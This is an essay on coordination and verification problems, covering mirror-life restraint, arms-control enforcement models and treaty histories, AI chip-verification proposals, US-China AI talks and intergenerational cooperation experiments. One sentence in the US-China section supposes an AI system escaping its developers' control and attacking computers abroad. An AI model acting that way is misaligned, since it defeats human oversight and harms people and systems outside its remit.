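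The number of capable actors is the main worry for the long run. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), a RAND publication, estimates that scientists might be able to within 10 to 30 years. If twenty laboratories could then do it, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going ahead in any year, the chance that at least one would do so within 30 years would be 45 percent. Persuasion lowers each laboratory's chance of going ahead, while controls on money and materials can reduce the number of laboratories able to. Organizers of the Singapore meeting, in their Straits Times article, call for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, which would help reduce that number.

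The Mint article says that the restraint has held so far and gives five reasons. Scientists in the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, the field was small, its pioneers were open to persuasion, no company had invested in the dangerous capability, and no state had staked its position on developing it first. The article contrasts this with artificial intelligence, where companies and states have invested heavily. The five reasons are plausible, but less than two years of restraint is weak evidence for them. In 2024 the scientists thought the capability was at least a decade away, so a laboratory that wanted to defect couldn't have succeeded yet. The restraint will face a real test when a determined team could develop the capability in a year or two.

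Scientists disagree more about how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be, and which research to stop, than about whether to make one. The synthetic biologist John Glass has said that almost everyone considers making one a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). But British government science advisers have stressed that the bacterium's reversed structure might also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Many of the risks are extrapolations that nobody could confirm without making the organism, according to the Straits Times article. Supporters of a moratorium therefore can't prove their case, and opponents would have to take the full risk to disprove it. Since a mirror bacterium offers hardly any practical benefit of its own, waiting seems clearly the better choice.

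It is harder to agree on limits for the research that leads toward a mirror cell. Individual mirror molecules are useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and one drug built almost entirely from mirror-form amino acids already treats dialysis patients. But techniques for making larger mirror molecules could also bring a mirror cell closer. If the limit comes late in the process, many laboratories could end up one step short of the organism, and the number of actors in the formula would be large. An early limit would deprive patients of treatments and give researchers more reason to ignore it. The organizers of the Singapore meeting suggest increasing scrutiny in stages as research starts to combine the necessary capabilities, but scientists haven't agreed where those stages should begin.

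## Checking and enforcing promises between rivals

A laboratory gives up very little by promising not to make a mirror bacterium, but a government that promises to give up a weapon may gain a great deal by secretly keeping it. No higher authority can punish that government, so its rivals need to know how soon they would notice a violation and what they could do about it.

### How late punishment can come

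Suppose two governments have signed an arms treaty and expect to deal with each other indefinitely. While both comply, each gets a payoff of *c* a year. A government that cheats gets *d* a year for a lag of *L* years, until its rival stops complying too, and *p* a year from then on. Later payoffs count for less, so each government multiplies next year's payoff by a discount factor *w* between 0 and 1, the following year's by *w*², and so on.

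Complying forever is then worth *c*/(1 − *w*). A government that cheats collects *d* for *L* years and *p* afterwards, which is worth

[*d*(1 − *w*ᴸ) + *pw*ᴸ]/(1 − *w*).

Complying is at least as good as cheating if

*w*ᴸ ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*).

With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, *d* is 5, *c* is 3 and *p* is 1, so *w*ᴸ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. This means the promise holds if a payoff at the end of the lag counts for at least half as much as one today.

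| Discount factor per year | Longest lag at which keeping the promise pays |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 years |
| 0.90 | 6.6 years |
| 0.95 | 13.5 years |
| 0.99 | 69 years |

The discount factor also has to include the chance that the relationship ends. A leader who has an annual discount factor of 0.95 and a 10 percent chance of losing power each year, and who doesn't care what happens after that, has an effective discount factor of 0.855. The longest workable lag then falls from 13.5 years to 4.4.

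Inspectors rarely find a breach on a fixed date. If they have the same chance of finding it each year, and punishment starts the year after they do, even an unreliable inspection system can deter cheating. With the standard payoffs and a discount factor of 0.95, a one in nineteen chance each year is enough. The required chance rises with the payoff from cheating. If that payoff were 20 a year instead of 5, inspectors would need a 45 percent chance of finding the breach each year. If it were more than 41, even certain discovery within a year wouldn't deter cheating.

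These figures hold only if somebody punishes the cheater. In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé warned that a government might cheat even if it expected to be caught, because it doubted that its rivals would respond.

The threat of punishment cannot deter a breach that would leave nobody able to punish the cheater. A secret weapon could do this by letting its owner disarm every rival, or by killing everyone in an accident. Inspectors therefore have to find such a breach before the cheater completes it. If a weapon takes two years to build, discovering the project after one year leaves a year to stop it.

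### Agreeing on terms

Rivals also have to agree on what to promise, and expecting a long future together can make this harder, even though it helps with enforcement. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) uses a game model to show that governments have more reason to hold out for a better deal when they expect it to last. Fearon suggests that this helps explain the long standoffs in trade and arms talks.

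Suppose two governments are choosing between two versions of a treaty. Each version favors a different government, giving it 4 a year and its rival 2. Without a treaty, each gets 1 a year. A government that holds out for a year rather than accept its worse version loses 1. If its rival gives in during that year, it gains an extra 2 in every later year. Holding out is worthwhile if the chance of the rival giving in is above (1 − *w*)/(2*w*), where *w* is the discount factor. This threshold is 50 percent when *w* is 0.5, but less than 3 percent at 0.95 and about half a percent at 0.99. Two patient governments may therefore spend years without a treaty, although either version would leave both better off.

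A second difficulty arises when power is shifting, because a government can't commit to ignoring the strength it will have later. Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. A would win a war today with a probability of 70 percent, so fighting is worth 60 to it. In five years, when B has finished rearming, the odds will be reversed. B will then expect 60 from a war and won't settle for less, which leaves A with at most 40. B could promise today to let A keep 65 permanently, and both would prefer that to fighting now. But B would gain by breaking the promise in five years, so A may attack while it still has the advantage.

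Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Inspectors alone can't solve it, because B isn't hiding anything. A treaty that stops B from rearming could solve it, but a country that expects to grow stronger usually prefers to negotiate later.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but didn't provide for routine inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

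The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official sponsors, greatly expanded its own weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people and made weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official story plausible. In 1992 Meselson was able to take a team to the city. They worked out where the victims had been on the likely day of the release and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind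 of the military site.

Western governments learned how large the programme was in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The treaty had been in force for fourteen years. With standard payoffs and a discount factor of 0.95, cheating becomes worthwhile at a detection lag slightly shorter than that, but the match means little because nobody knows the Soviet leaders' real payoffs. The punishment was also mild. Britain and the United States complained to Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they didn't want to weaken him. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

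The lack of inspections also meant that a government that complied couldn't prove it. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that until he toured American sites in December 1991, he had believed it was continuing in secret. Some Soviet officials may therefore have thought that their own programme was a response to an American breach.

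Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial secrets without catching violators. The argument has some merit, because the same fermentation tanks can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample. Still, a programme with tens of thousands of employees would have been hard to hide from regular visitors, and even a small yearly chance of discovery can matter.

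### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, shows what inspectors can do when the forbidden object is large. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched.

Inspectors first checked each side's declared numbers, and could then visit listed sites at short notice up to twenty times a year. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25. Because the two missiles had similar first stages, the Americans were allowed to measure large vehicles leaving the gate and X-ray missile canisters. The complete ban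 also made checking easier, because a single forbidden missile proved a breach, whereas under a numerical limit inspectors would have needed to count them all.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. According to American officials, Russia started testing a banned cruise missile around 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and left it in 2019. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own.

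Better inspections might have exposed the missile sooner, but they wouldn't have removed Russia's reason for wanting it. Vladimir Putin complained in 2007 that other countries near Russia were acquiring such missiles while the treaty barred Russia from having them. A promise that satisfied the enforcement condition in 1987 may fail it twenty years later because incentives have changed, even if inspections are just as good.

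### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they don't divert nuclear material. Until the 1990s its inspectors mainly compared governments' declarations with the material on site, so they had little chance of finding a factory that a government hadn't declared.

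Inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were secretly working to enrich uranium, some of them in other buildings at the same centre. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to turn safeguarded reactor fuel into a bomb within about six months. The Gulf War interrupted this effort, but a programme that fast might have finished between two inspections, or too soon after discovery for anyone to stop it.

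UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, with help from a defector and satellite images. The Security Council had imposed their inspection powers on a defeated Iraq, but Iraqi guards still fired over their heads when they tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment.

The IAEA then changed its methods. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that more than 140 countries have since brought into force. Under the protocol, governments declare much more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit other places at short notice. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and analyse the dust, because microscopic particles can reveal past enrichment.

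The agency also sets its inspection schedule by how quickly a country could turn material into a bomb. It aims to detect a diversion within a month for material that is nearly ready to use, within three months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. This follows the rule that inspectors must detect a decisive breach before it is complete.

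North Korea's case shows that early detection isn't always enough to stop a country from building a bomb. In 1992 the agency's samples revealed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. It refused further access, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Over those fourteen years, other governments negotiated, offered fuel and imposed sanctions, but they thought a war too dangerous, partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

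### Listening for explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has excellent monitoring but has never taken effect. All 44 countries that had significant nuclear technology at the time must first ratify it, so any one of them can block it. The United States and China are among those that haven't ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Its members have nevertheless built about 300 of the 337 monitoring stations and laboratories they planned. Different stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. The first was small for a nuclear explosion, with a yield of less than a kiloton, but more than twenty seismic stations recorded it. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon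 consistent with a release from the test site. In 2013 the network also recorded the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk.

Detection within minutes didn't stop North Korea from testing again, but it made a secret test by anyone else much riskier. Very small tests are harder to identify, especially if the explosion is muffled in a large underground cavity. In February 2026 an American diplomat accused China of testing in secret (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Inspectors could visit a suspected site, which might settle such a charge, but only once the treaty is in force.

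### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired on 5 February 2026. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and that Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. He said Russia couldn't admit American inspectors while NATO sought its defeat in Ukraine, but he pledged to respect the limits.

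Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both governments said until the end that they were observing those limits, although Russia had also stopped the required exchanges of data. That restraint is mildly encouraging, but three years of it without inspections prove little, because adding large numbers of warheads takes time and satellites could have seen some of the preparations.

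Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called the treaty a bad deal and wanted a new one that included China. The American official Thomas DiNanno argued that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made sense, and pointed to Russia's shorter-range weapons, which New START hadn't covered. Russia answered that a wider treaty should also include Britain and France.

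According to Fox News, the United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, with about 1,700 deployed on long-range missiles and bombers. Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) gives each more than 5,000, a figure that probably includes retired warheads, and puts China at more than 600. Experts expect China to have about 1,000 by 2030 and doubt that it will accept limits while it is still building. This resembles the commitment problem, in that China would bargain from a stronger position later, while the United States wants a limit before then. A treaty that froze today's numbers would leave China far behind, and equal limits for all three would require deep American and Russian cuts or allow China a large increase.

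Since New START expired, governments have talked about limits more than they have negotiated them. The day after it expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need to start talks quickly, but its spokesman doubted that they could extend the limits informally. In May, Trump proposed a three-way cap on warheads to Xi Jinping, China's leader, and said he got a very positive response. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said that Moscow and Washington were holding no dialogue on the subject and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

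Trump, Xi and Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit that The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) calls unprecedented. According to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and committed their countries to talks on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable. No treaty currently limits the size of any of the three arsenals.

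### Is AI harder to control than weapons?

Governments and companies that want to slow the development of advanced AI together would also need a way to check one another. In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that controlling AI would be harder than controlling nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. He compares AI with successful arms control on eight points, including strategic value, ease of verification, cost of entry and availability of substitutes, and concludes that AI is harder to control on all of them. For example, the same AI systems serve civilian and military purposes, so a government can't give up one use and keep the other as easily as it could scrap a missile and keep its space rockets. Governments could also give up biological weapons more easily because they had other ways to deter an attack, whereas AI has no obvious substitute.

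Dasdan also notes that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation only if the parties are patient, expect to keep dealing with each other and can observe what the others do. He thinks these conditions fail for AI. He overstates the need for perfect observation, since a modest yearly chance of discovery can be enough to deter a breach that brings a modest advantage. His stronger point is that if a government believes the first country to build a very capable system would gain a permanent lead, a breach could end the repeated dealings that sustain cooperation.

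The paper's other evidence is less convincing. Dasdan's "Tragedy Index" rates transformative AI as orders of magnitude harder to govern than nuclear weapons, but the index can't be more reliable than the ratings behind it. He also cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. They were already at war and had made no promise to limit drones, so the case is weak evidence about whether a peacetime treaty with inspections could hold.

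It is also questionable whether AI has low entry costs. Many groups can build useful AI systems, but training the most capable ones takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Most verification proposals start with these chips, which sit in large data centres that use enough electricity to be hard to hide.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for checking how AI models are trained. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the training run that inspectors could use to check that the declared process produced that snapshot. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could secretly collect enough for a large run. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways of checking, including security features inside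 chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Together, six imperfect checks could have a good chance of catching a violation if they didn't share a weakness.

Much of this technology still has to be developed and tested against people trying to defeat it. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips, so a limit based on computing power would catch less over time unless governments kept lowering it. A stolen or secretly copied model can also run elsewhere without a new training run for inspectors to detect. If a forbidden run takes four months, inspectors who report once a year may report it too late to stop it.

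Developers trying to pace AI development jointly, as the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" calls for, would face both these limits on verification and the problem of bargaining over terms. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* discusses the bargaining problem in a related setting, where developers want to prevent destructive conflict between their future AI systems. They could make their systems compatible or build one system together. Either would be better than failing to coordinate, but each developer may prefer a different arrangement. If they release new systems repeatedly, one developer may refuse to coordinate on one release in the hope of better terms on the next, much as governments do in Fearon's account.

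The essay suggests that agreement may be easier while developers don't yet know which arrangement will favour them, because they have less to fight over and the benefit of avoiding a disaster is already clear. If that is right, an agreement gets harder to reach as one side pulls ahead and knows it. But the essay also points out that a clear leader may choose an arrangement that others then follow. That works when everyone mainly wants to match the others, as with the radio crews. In a race for a permanent advantage, a follower might prefer to keep trying to catch up.

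### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to create a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's announcement, which uses "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue but otherwise closely matches the American one. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions limits on development.

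The two countries also plan to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first meeting in September, and the governments set the next one for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China has said it wants the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

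An incident channel could prevent a disaster that neither side wants. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked computers abroad, a quick call might persuade the other government that the attack wasn't deliberate. Shared tests could narrow disagreements about how dangerous a system is. But if the two sides ever agreed to forbid a system, neither measure would reveal whether the other side was secretly training it.

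After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The two governments haven't explained how they would monitor compliance and still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human involvement is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

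Such a promise would be very hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a military could remove the human from a decision by changing software, and its rival might not find out until a war began. Even a human who formally approves each strike may have only seconds to review a machine's recommendation. The promise may still hold for the gravest decisions, because neither leader has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a nuclear war. It is weaker where deciding faster helps win battles. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless there are clear limits.

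The United States and China are still racing to build better AI while they talk. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, but his administration tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips the same week, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chip controls may slow China while negotiators work, but they also give it a reason to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to track. A country that believes it is catching up in AI has the same reason to put off a binding limit as China has with nuclear warheads.

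## Why cooperation with later generations is hard

Later generations cannot punish or reward the living, whereas rivals may find out and respond when a government breaks an arms treaty. *Justice and Future Generations* quotes Joseph Addison's joke in *The Spectator* in 1714 that he "would fain see Posterity do something for us".

### Payments in one direction

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner named this difficulty the pure intergenerational problem in 2003 and compared it with the prisoner's dilemma in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner, 2006). In the pure version, generations don't overlap. Each one can choose whether to limit its pollution, and the damage falls only on later generations.

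For example, suppose each generation can give up 1 unit to spare the next a loss of 3. If they all do, every generation after the first loses 1 unit instead of 3, so these later generations all prefer that outcome. The first generation just loses 1, because it has no predecessors to help it. But whatever the others do, each generation saves 1 unit by not contributing.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Pure intergenerational problem |
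|---|---|---|
| Who prefers joint restraint to joint pollution? | Every party | Every generation except the first |
| What does each party gain most from doing? | Polluting, whatever the others do | Polluting, whatever the others do |
| Why does nobody punish polluters? | The parties haven't set up an institution to do it | The victims and the polluters are never alive together |
| What could change the incentives? | Sanctions, repeated dealings, links to trade or security | None of these |

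The exclusion of the first generation can also undermine cooperation among later ones. If the first generation pollutes, the second suffers a loss of 3 whatever it does, and restraint would only add a loss of 1. The second then has no more to gain from restraint than the first did, and the same is true of the third if the second pollutes. A conditional promise can't break this chain. In a prisoner's dilemma, one party's offer to cooperate if the other does is worth something to the other. But even if the second generation could make the first that offer, the first would gain nothing, because the second's restraint helps only the third.

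Gardiner thinks this problem explains the weakness of climate policy more than free riding between countries does. Governments that care only about their present citizens could negotiate a treaty that suits everyone alive and still cut emissions far less than later generations need. He also suspects that people alive today find it convenient to focus on disputes between countries, because these make delay look excusable. His suspicion is hard to test because the disputes are real. Delay makes the problem worse, since each generation adds carbon to the atmosphere and builds more equipment that burns fossil fuels.

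The pure problem fits slow harms best, since a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also kill the people who failed to prevent it. But even then, a precaution may require the living to give up 10 units of benefit for only 4 in added safety. Purely self-interested people would reject it, even if it provided 400 units across all generations.

### What overlapping lives can do

Real generations overlap, and economists have shown that this can restore cooperation. In 1986 Jacques Crémer showed that when members of an organisation join and retire at different times, younger members may keep working hard, even though everyone eventually leaves, because they expect their juniors to do the same for them later. In 1992 Michihiro Kandori extended the result to a wide range of repeated games, provided that lives overlap for long enough.

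In a simple version of this idea, everybody lives for two periods, youth and old age. A young person can give up 1 to provide an old person with care worth 3. The rule is that the young look after the old, but may refuse anyone who broke the rule in their own youth. Following the rule therefore means giving up 1 now to receive 3 later. This is worthwhile if the weight a young person puts on a benefit in old age relative to one today, multiplied by the chance that a younger generation will exist to provide it, is at least one third.

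This arrangement depends on nobody knowing which generation will be the last. The young members of a generation that knew it was the last would have nobody to reward them, so they would refuse to contribute. The generation before would foresee this and refuse too, and so would each earlier generation, back to the present. If a generation knows only that it might be the last, the arrangement can survive.

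*Mutual advantage contractarianism and future generations* (1999) discusses a similar argument by the philosopher David Gauthier, using the example of a person who sets aside £10,000 for a nephew. People who save the money get care in old age that would cost more than £10,000 to buy, so those who spend it end up poorer. The article notes that the threat of losing this care can work even if the person and the beneficiary are never alive at the same time. But someone alive at the same time as the person has to withhold the care if the money is spent, and needs a reason to do so.

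That reason is missing when a harm appears only after everyone now alive is dead. Suppose a badly built waste store will leak in 200 years. Young people could refuse to look after anyone who had built such a store, and in theory fear of this might make every generation build safely. But the leak will not hurt the young either, and they too would save money by building cheaply. Everyone alive would therefore gain by agreeing to drop this penalty from the rule, and those who would object haven't been born. The living would not all gain by ending care for the old, because the old would lose it at once and the young would lose it later.

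Gardiner accepts that the overlap between generations complicates his argument but doesn't think it solves the problem. For climate change, at least, the delays support his view. He cites an estimate that 17 to 33 percent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the air after a thousand years.

*Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which some participants had a 50 percent chance of receiving the shared resource again in the next generation. They cooperated more than people without that chance, except when the researchers also played sounds of people chatting, which may have made the group seem larger. A personal stake seems to encourage cooperation, but nobody alive today has such a stake in the year 2300.

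### What people did in experiments

All of this assumes that people care only about themselves. *Cooperating with the future*, a 2014 study by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, tested that assumption on Americans recruited online. Five people formed a generation and shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next generation if they took 50 or less in total; otherwise, every later generation got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80 percent chance that another would follow. The researchers started 20 pools under each set of rules.

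When participants chose freely, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10 units, which meant giving up half of what they could have earned. Yet only 4 of the 20 pools survived the first generation, and none reached the fourth generation intact. The weakest-link formula explains most of these failures. If each of five people has a 68 percent chance of showing restraint, all five do so only 15 percent of the time.

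Under a second rule, everybody voted on an amount and each person received the median, or middle, vote. All 20 pools survived for as long as their games lasted. A selfish participant would have voted to take everything, so voting worked only because most people were not selfish. Three restrained voters out of five could overrule the others, and at the old rate of restraint, such a majority would have formed 81 percent of the time. With voting, the share of restrained participants also rose to 88 percent, probably because nobody had to fear that others would take more. At that rate, a restrained majority forms almost 99 percent of the time.

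The vote had to bind everyone to protect the pool. In a third version of the experiment, three people were bound by a vote among themselves while the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the participants' choices, 84 percent of pools survived after 15 generations under full voting and 1.5 percent under partial voting. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol. The comparison is fair, since countries outside a treaty can undo much of its members' restraint.

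Even full voting doesn't protect a pool forever, because each new generation votes again. At the rate of loss in the simulation, half the pools would be gone after about sixty generations. Voting also worked less well when saving the pool required more restraint. Each time the researchers lowered the amount a group could safely take by 10 units, the chance of saving the pool fell by about 15 percentage points.

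The main result has held up so far. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 and found a significant effect in the same direction, according to *Cooperating with the future*, an entry in FORRT's replication database. Later studies have explored why free choice fails. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, 2026) compared generations of three people with generations of one. The pool held 60 units and refilled if a generation took no more than 30, so the fair share was again half of what each person could take.

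| | One person per generation | Three people per generation |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation choices showing restraint | 97.8% | 69.9% |
| Choices showing restraint in generations 2 to 4 | 96.4% | 76.4% |
| Expected survival of the pool, out of five generations | 4.7 | 1.7 |

The survival figures come from average rates of restraint. Simulations using the actual choices gave longer survival, because some people took much less than their share and made up for those who took more. Bayle and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is distrust among contemporaries, rather than indifference to the future. The results from single decision-makers do suggest this, but participants decided before learning which generation they would belong to, which may have made them more impartial than people who know they come first.

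If distrust among contemporaries is the problem, they might police one another. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, found that letting participants punish members of their own generation partly sustained cooperation. Reminding people of later generations may also help. *When money is not enough* (2026) found, in two experiments with more than a thousand participants each, that people were more likely to make sustainable choices when they knew a later generation would be affected.

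An earlier experiment was much less encouraging. In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) used a version of Milinski's threshold game, with the same €40 for each of six players and the same €120 target. If a group reached the target, each member earned a €45 bonus. Some groups would get the bonus the next day and others after seven weeks. For the rest, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, which would take decades to absorb much carbon.

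Seven of the ten groups with a next-day bonus reached the target, according to CleanTechnica (2013). Groups with the seven-week delay cooperated somewhat less, and every group with the oak-tree bonus missed the target. Many players in the oak-tree groups contributed at first, according to UBC Science's *Delayed gratification hurts climate change cooperation*. Jochem Marotzke, one of the researchers, concluded in *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) that people who make an effort for the climate need to benefit materially from it in the short term.

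That conclusion goes further than the experiment. A fair contribution of €20 left a player €25 better off if the bonus came in cash, and €20 worse off if it went to trees. Players may also have thought an oak tree was a poor substitute for €45 in cash. And because everyone chose freely, the groups faced the same distrust that ruined most of Hauser's unregulated pools. Across the experiments, groups usually failed to provide for later generations when their members chose freely. The results conflict on whether people would accept the sacrifice if they could count on one another, and here the voting results and the single decision-makers seem to be the better evidence. But Hauser's participants could earn a bonus of at most a dollar, and giving up half of that is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up cheap energy.

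### The paradox of doom

A generation that cares about its successors may still hesitate to invest for them if it doubts they will exist. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people therefore have less reason to prevent extinction when it seems more likely.

In the model, each person has a yearly chance *m* of dying, and humanity has a yearly chance *M* of dying out. A selfish person multiplies the value of a payoff by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) for each year of delay, since either event would prevent them from enjoying it. A person who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves can ignore *m* if the population is stable, because births make up for deaths, but must still count *M*, because extinction leaves no descendants. To that person, a benefit 100 years away is worth (1 − *M*)¹⁰⁰ of its full value, which is about 90 percent if the yearly extinction risk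 is 0.1 percent and about 37 percent if it is 1 percent.

Growiec and Prettner count only the risk of extinction, so even a perfectly patient person should accept these figures. A sea wall that will be useful only in a century is worth less if there is a 63 percent chance that nobody will be alive by then. But for most decisions, ordinary impatience matters far more. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, which is typical in macroeconomic models, a benefit a century away keeps less than 1 percent of its value even if extinction is ignored.

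Unlike a sea wall, a measure against extinction changes *M* itself. The two economists name this as the one exception to their argument, because people who believe a measure will work can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. Whether a higher risk then weakens or strengthens the case for the measure depends on what the measure does.

We can check this for a perfectly patient person, who values every year of humanity's existence equally. If the yearly risk is a constant *M*, humanity can expect to last about 1/*M* more years, which is 1,000 years at 0.1 percent and 100 years at 1 percent. The table gives the expected gain in years from each of four measures.

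| Measure | If the yearly risk is now 0.1% | If the yearly risk is now 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cut this year's risk by 0.05 percentage points | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Halve this year's risk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Halve the risk permanently | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cut the risk to 0.01% for the next century, if it will fall to that level afterwards anyway | about 860 | about 6,300 |

The paradox holds in the first and third rows, because surviving this year is worth less if every later year will be just as dangerous. In the second row, a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel out. In the last row the paradox reverses. A safe and very long future follows the dangerous century, so the greater the danger now, the more there is to gain by removing it.

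The philosopher David Thorstad made a closely related argument before the paradox had its name. His *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) found that under many assumptions, high estimates of existential risk weaken the case for reducing it. The "time of perils" is the view that risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity gets through the present period, as in the last row of the table. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the same model to risks that change over time and to measures whose effects last for different periods, such as halving the risk for more than a year but not permanently.

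So the paradox applies to patient people only if they expect the danger to persist. Even then, their reason to act is weaker but can still be strong, because a hundred extra years of human existence would be worth an enormous expense.

### What to do now and what to leave

Patient people also have to decide which work to do themselves and which to leave to successors, who will know more. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compares our view of distant threats to nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on one danger may later find that another was worse, that the approach was wrong, or that others would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thinks it plausible that specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

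Other work gains from an early start. Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens. Training does too, because people can use their skills for longer. An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to start early because each stage depends on the one before, although Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He recommended that people spend the following decade mainly on choosing priorities, building skills and attracting support, and leave most research on particular risks until later. He allowed for some early research because a movement with no results to show would struggle to raise money or win academic respect.

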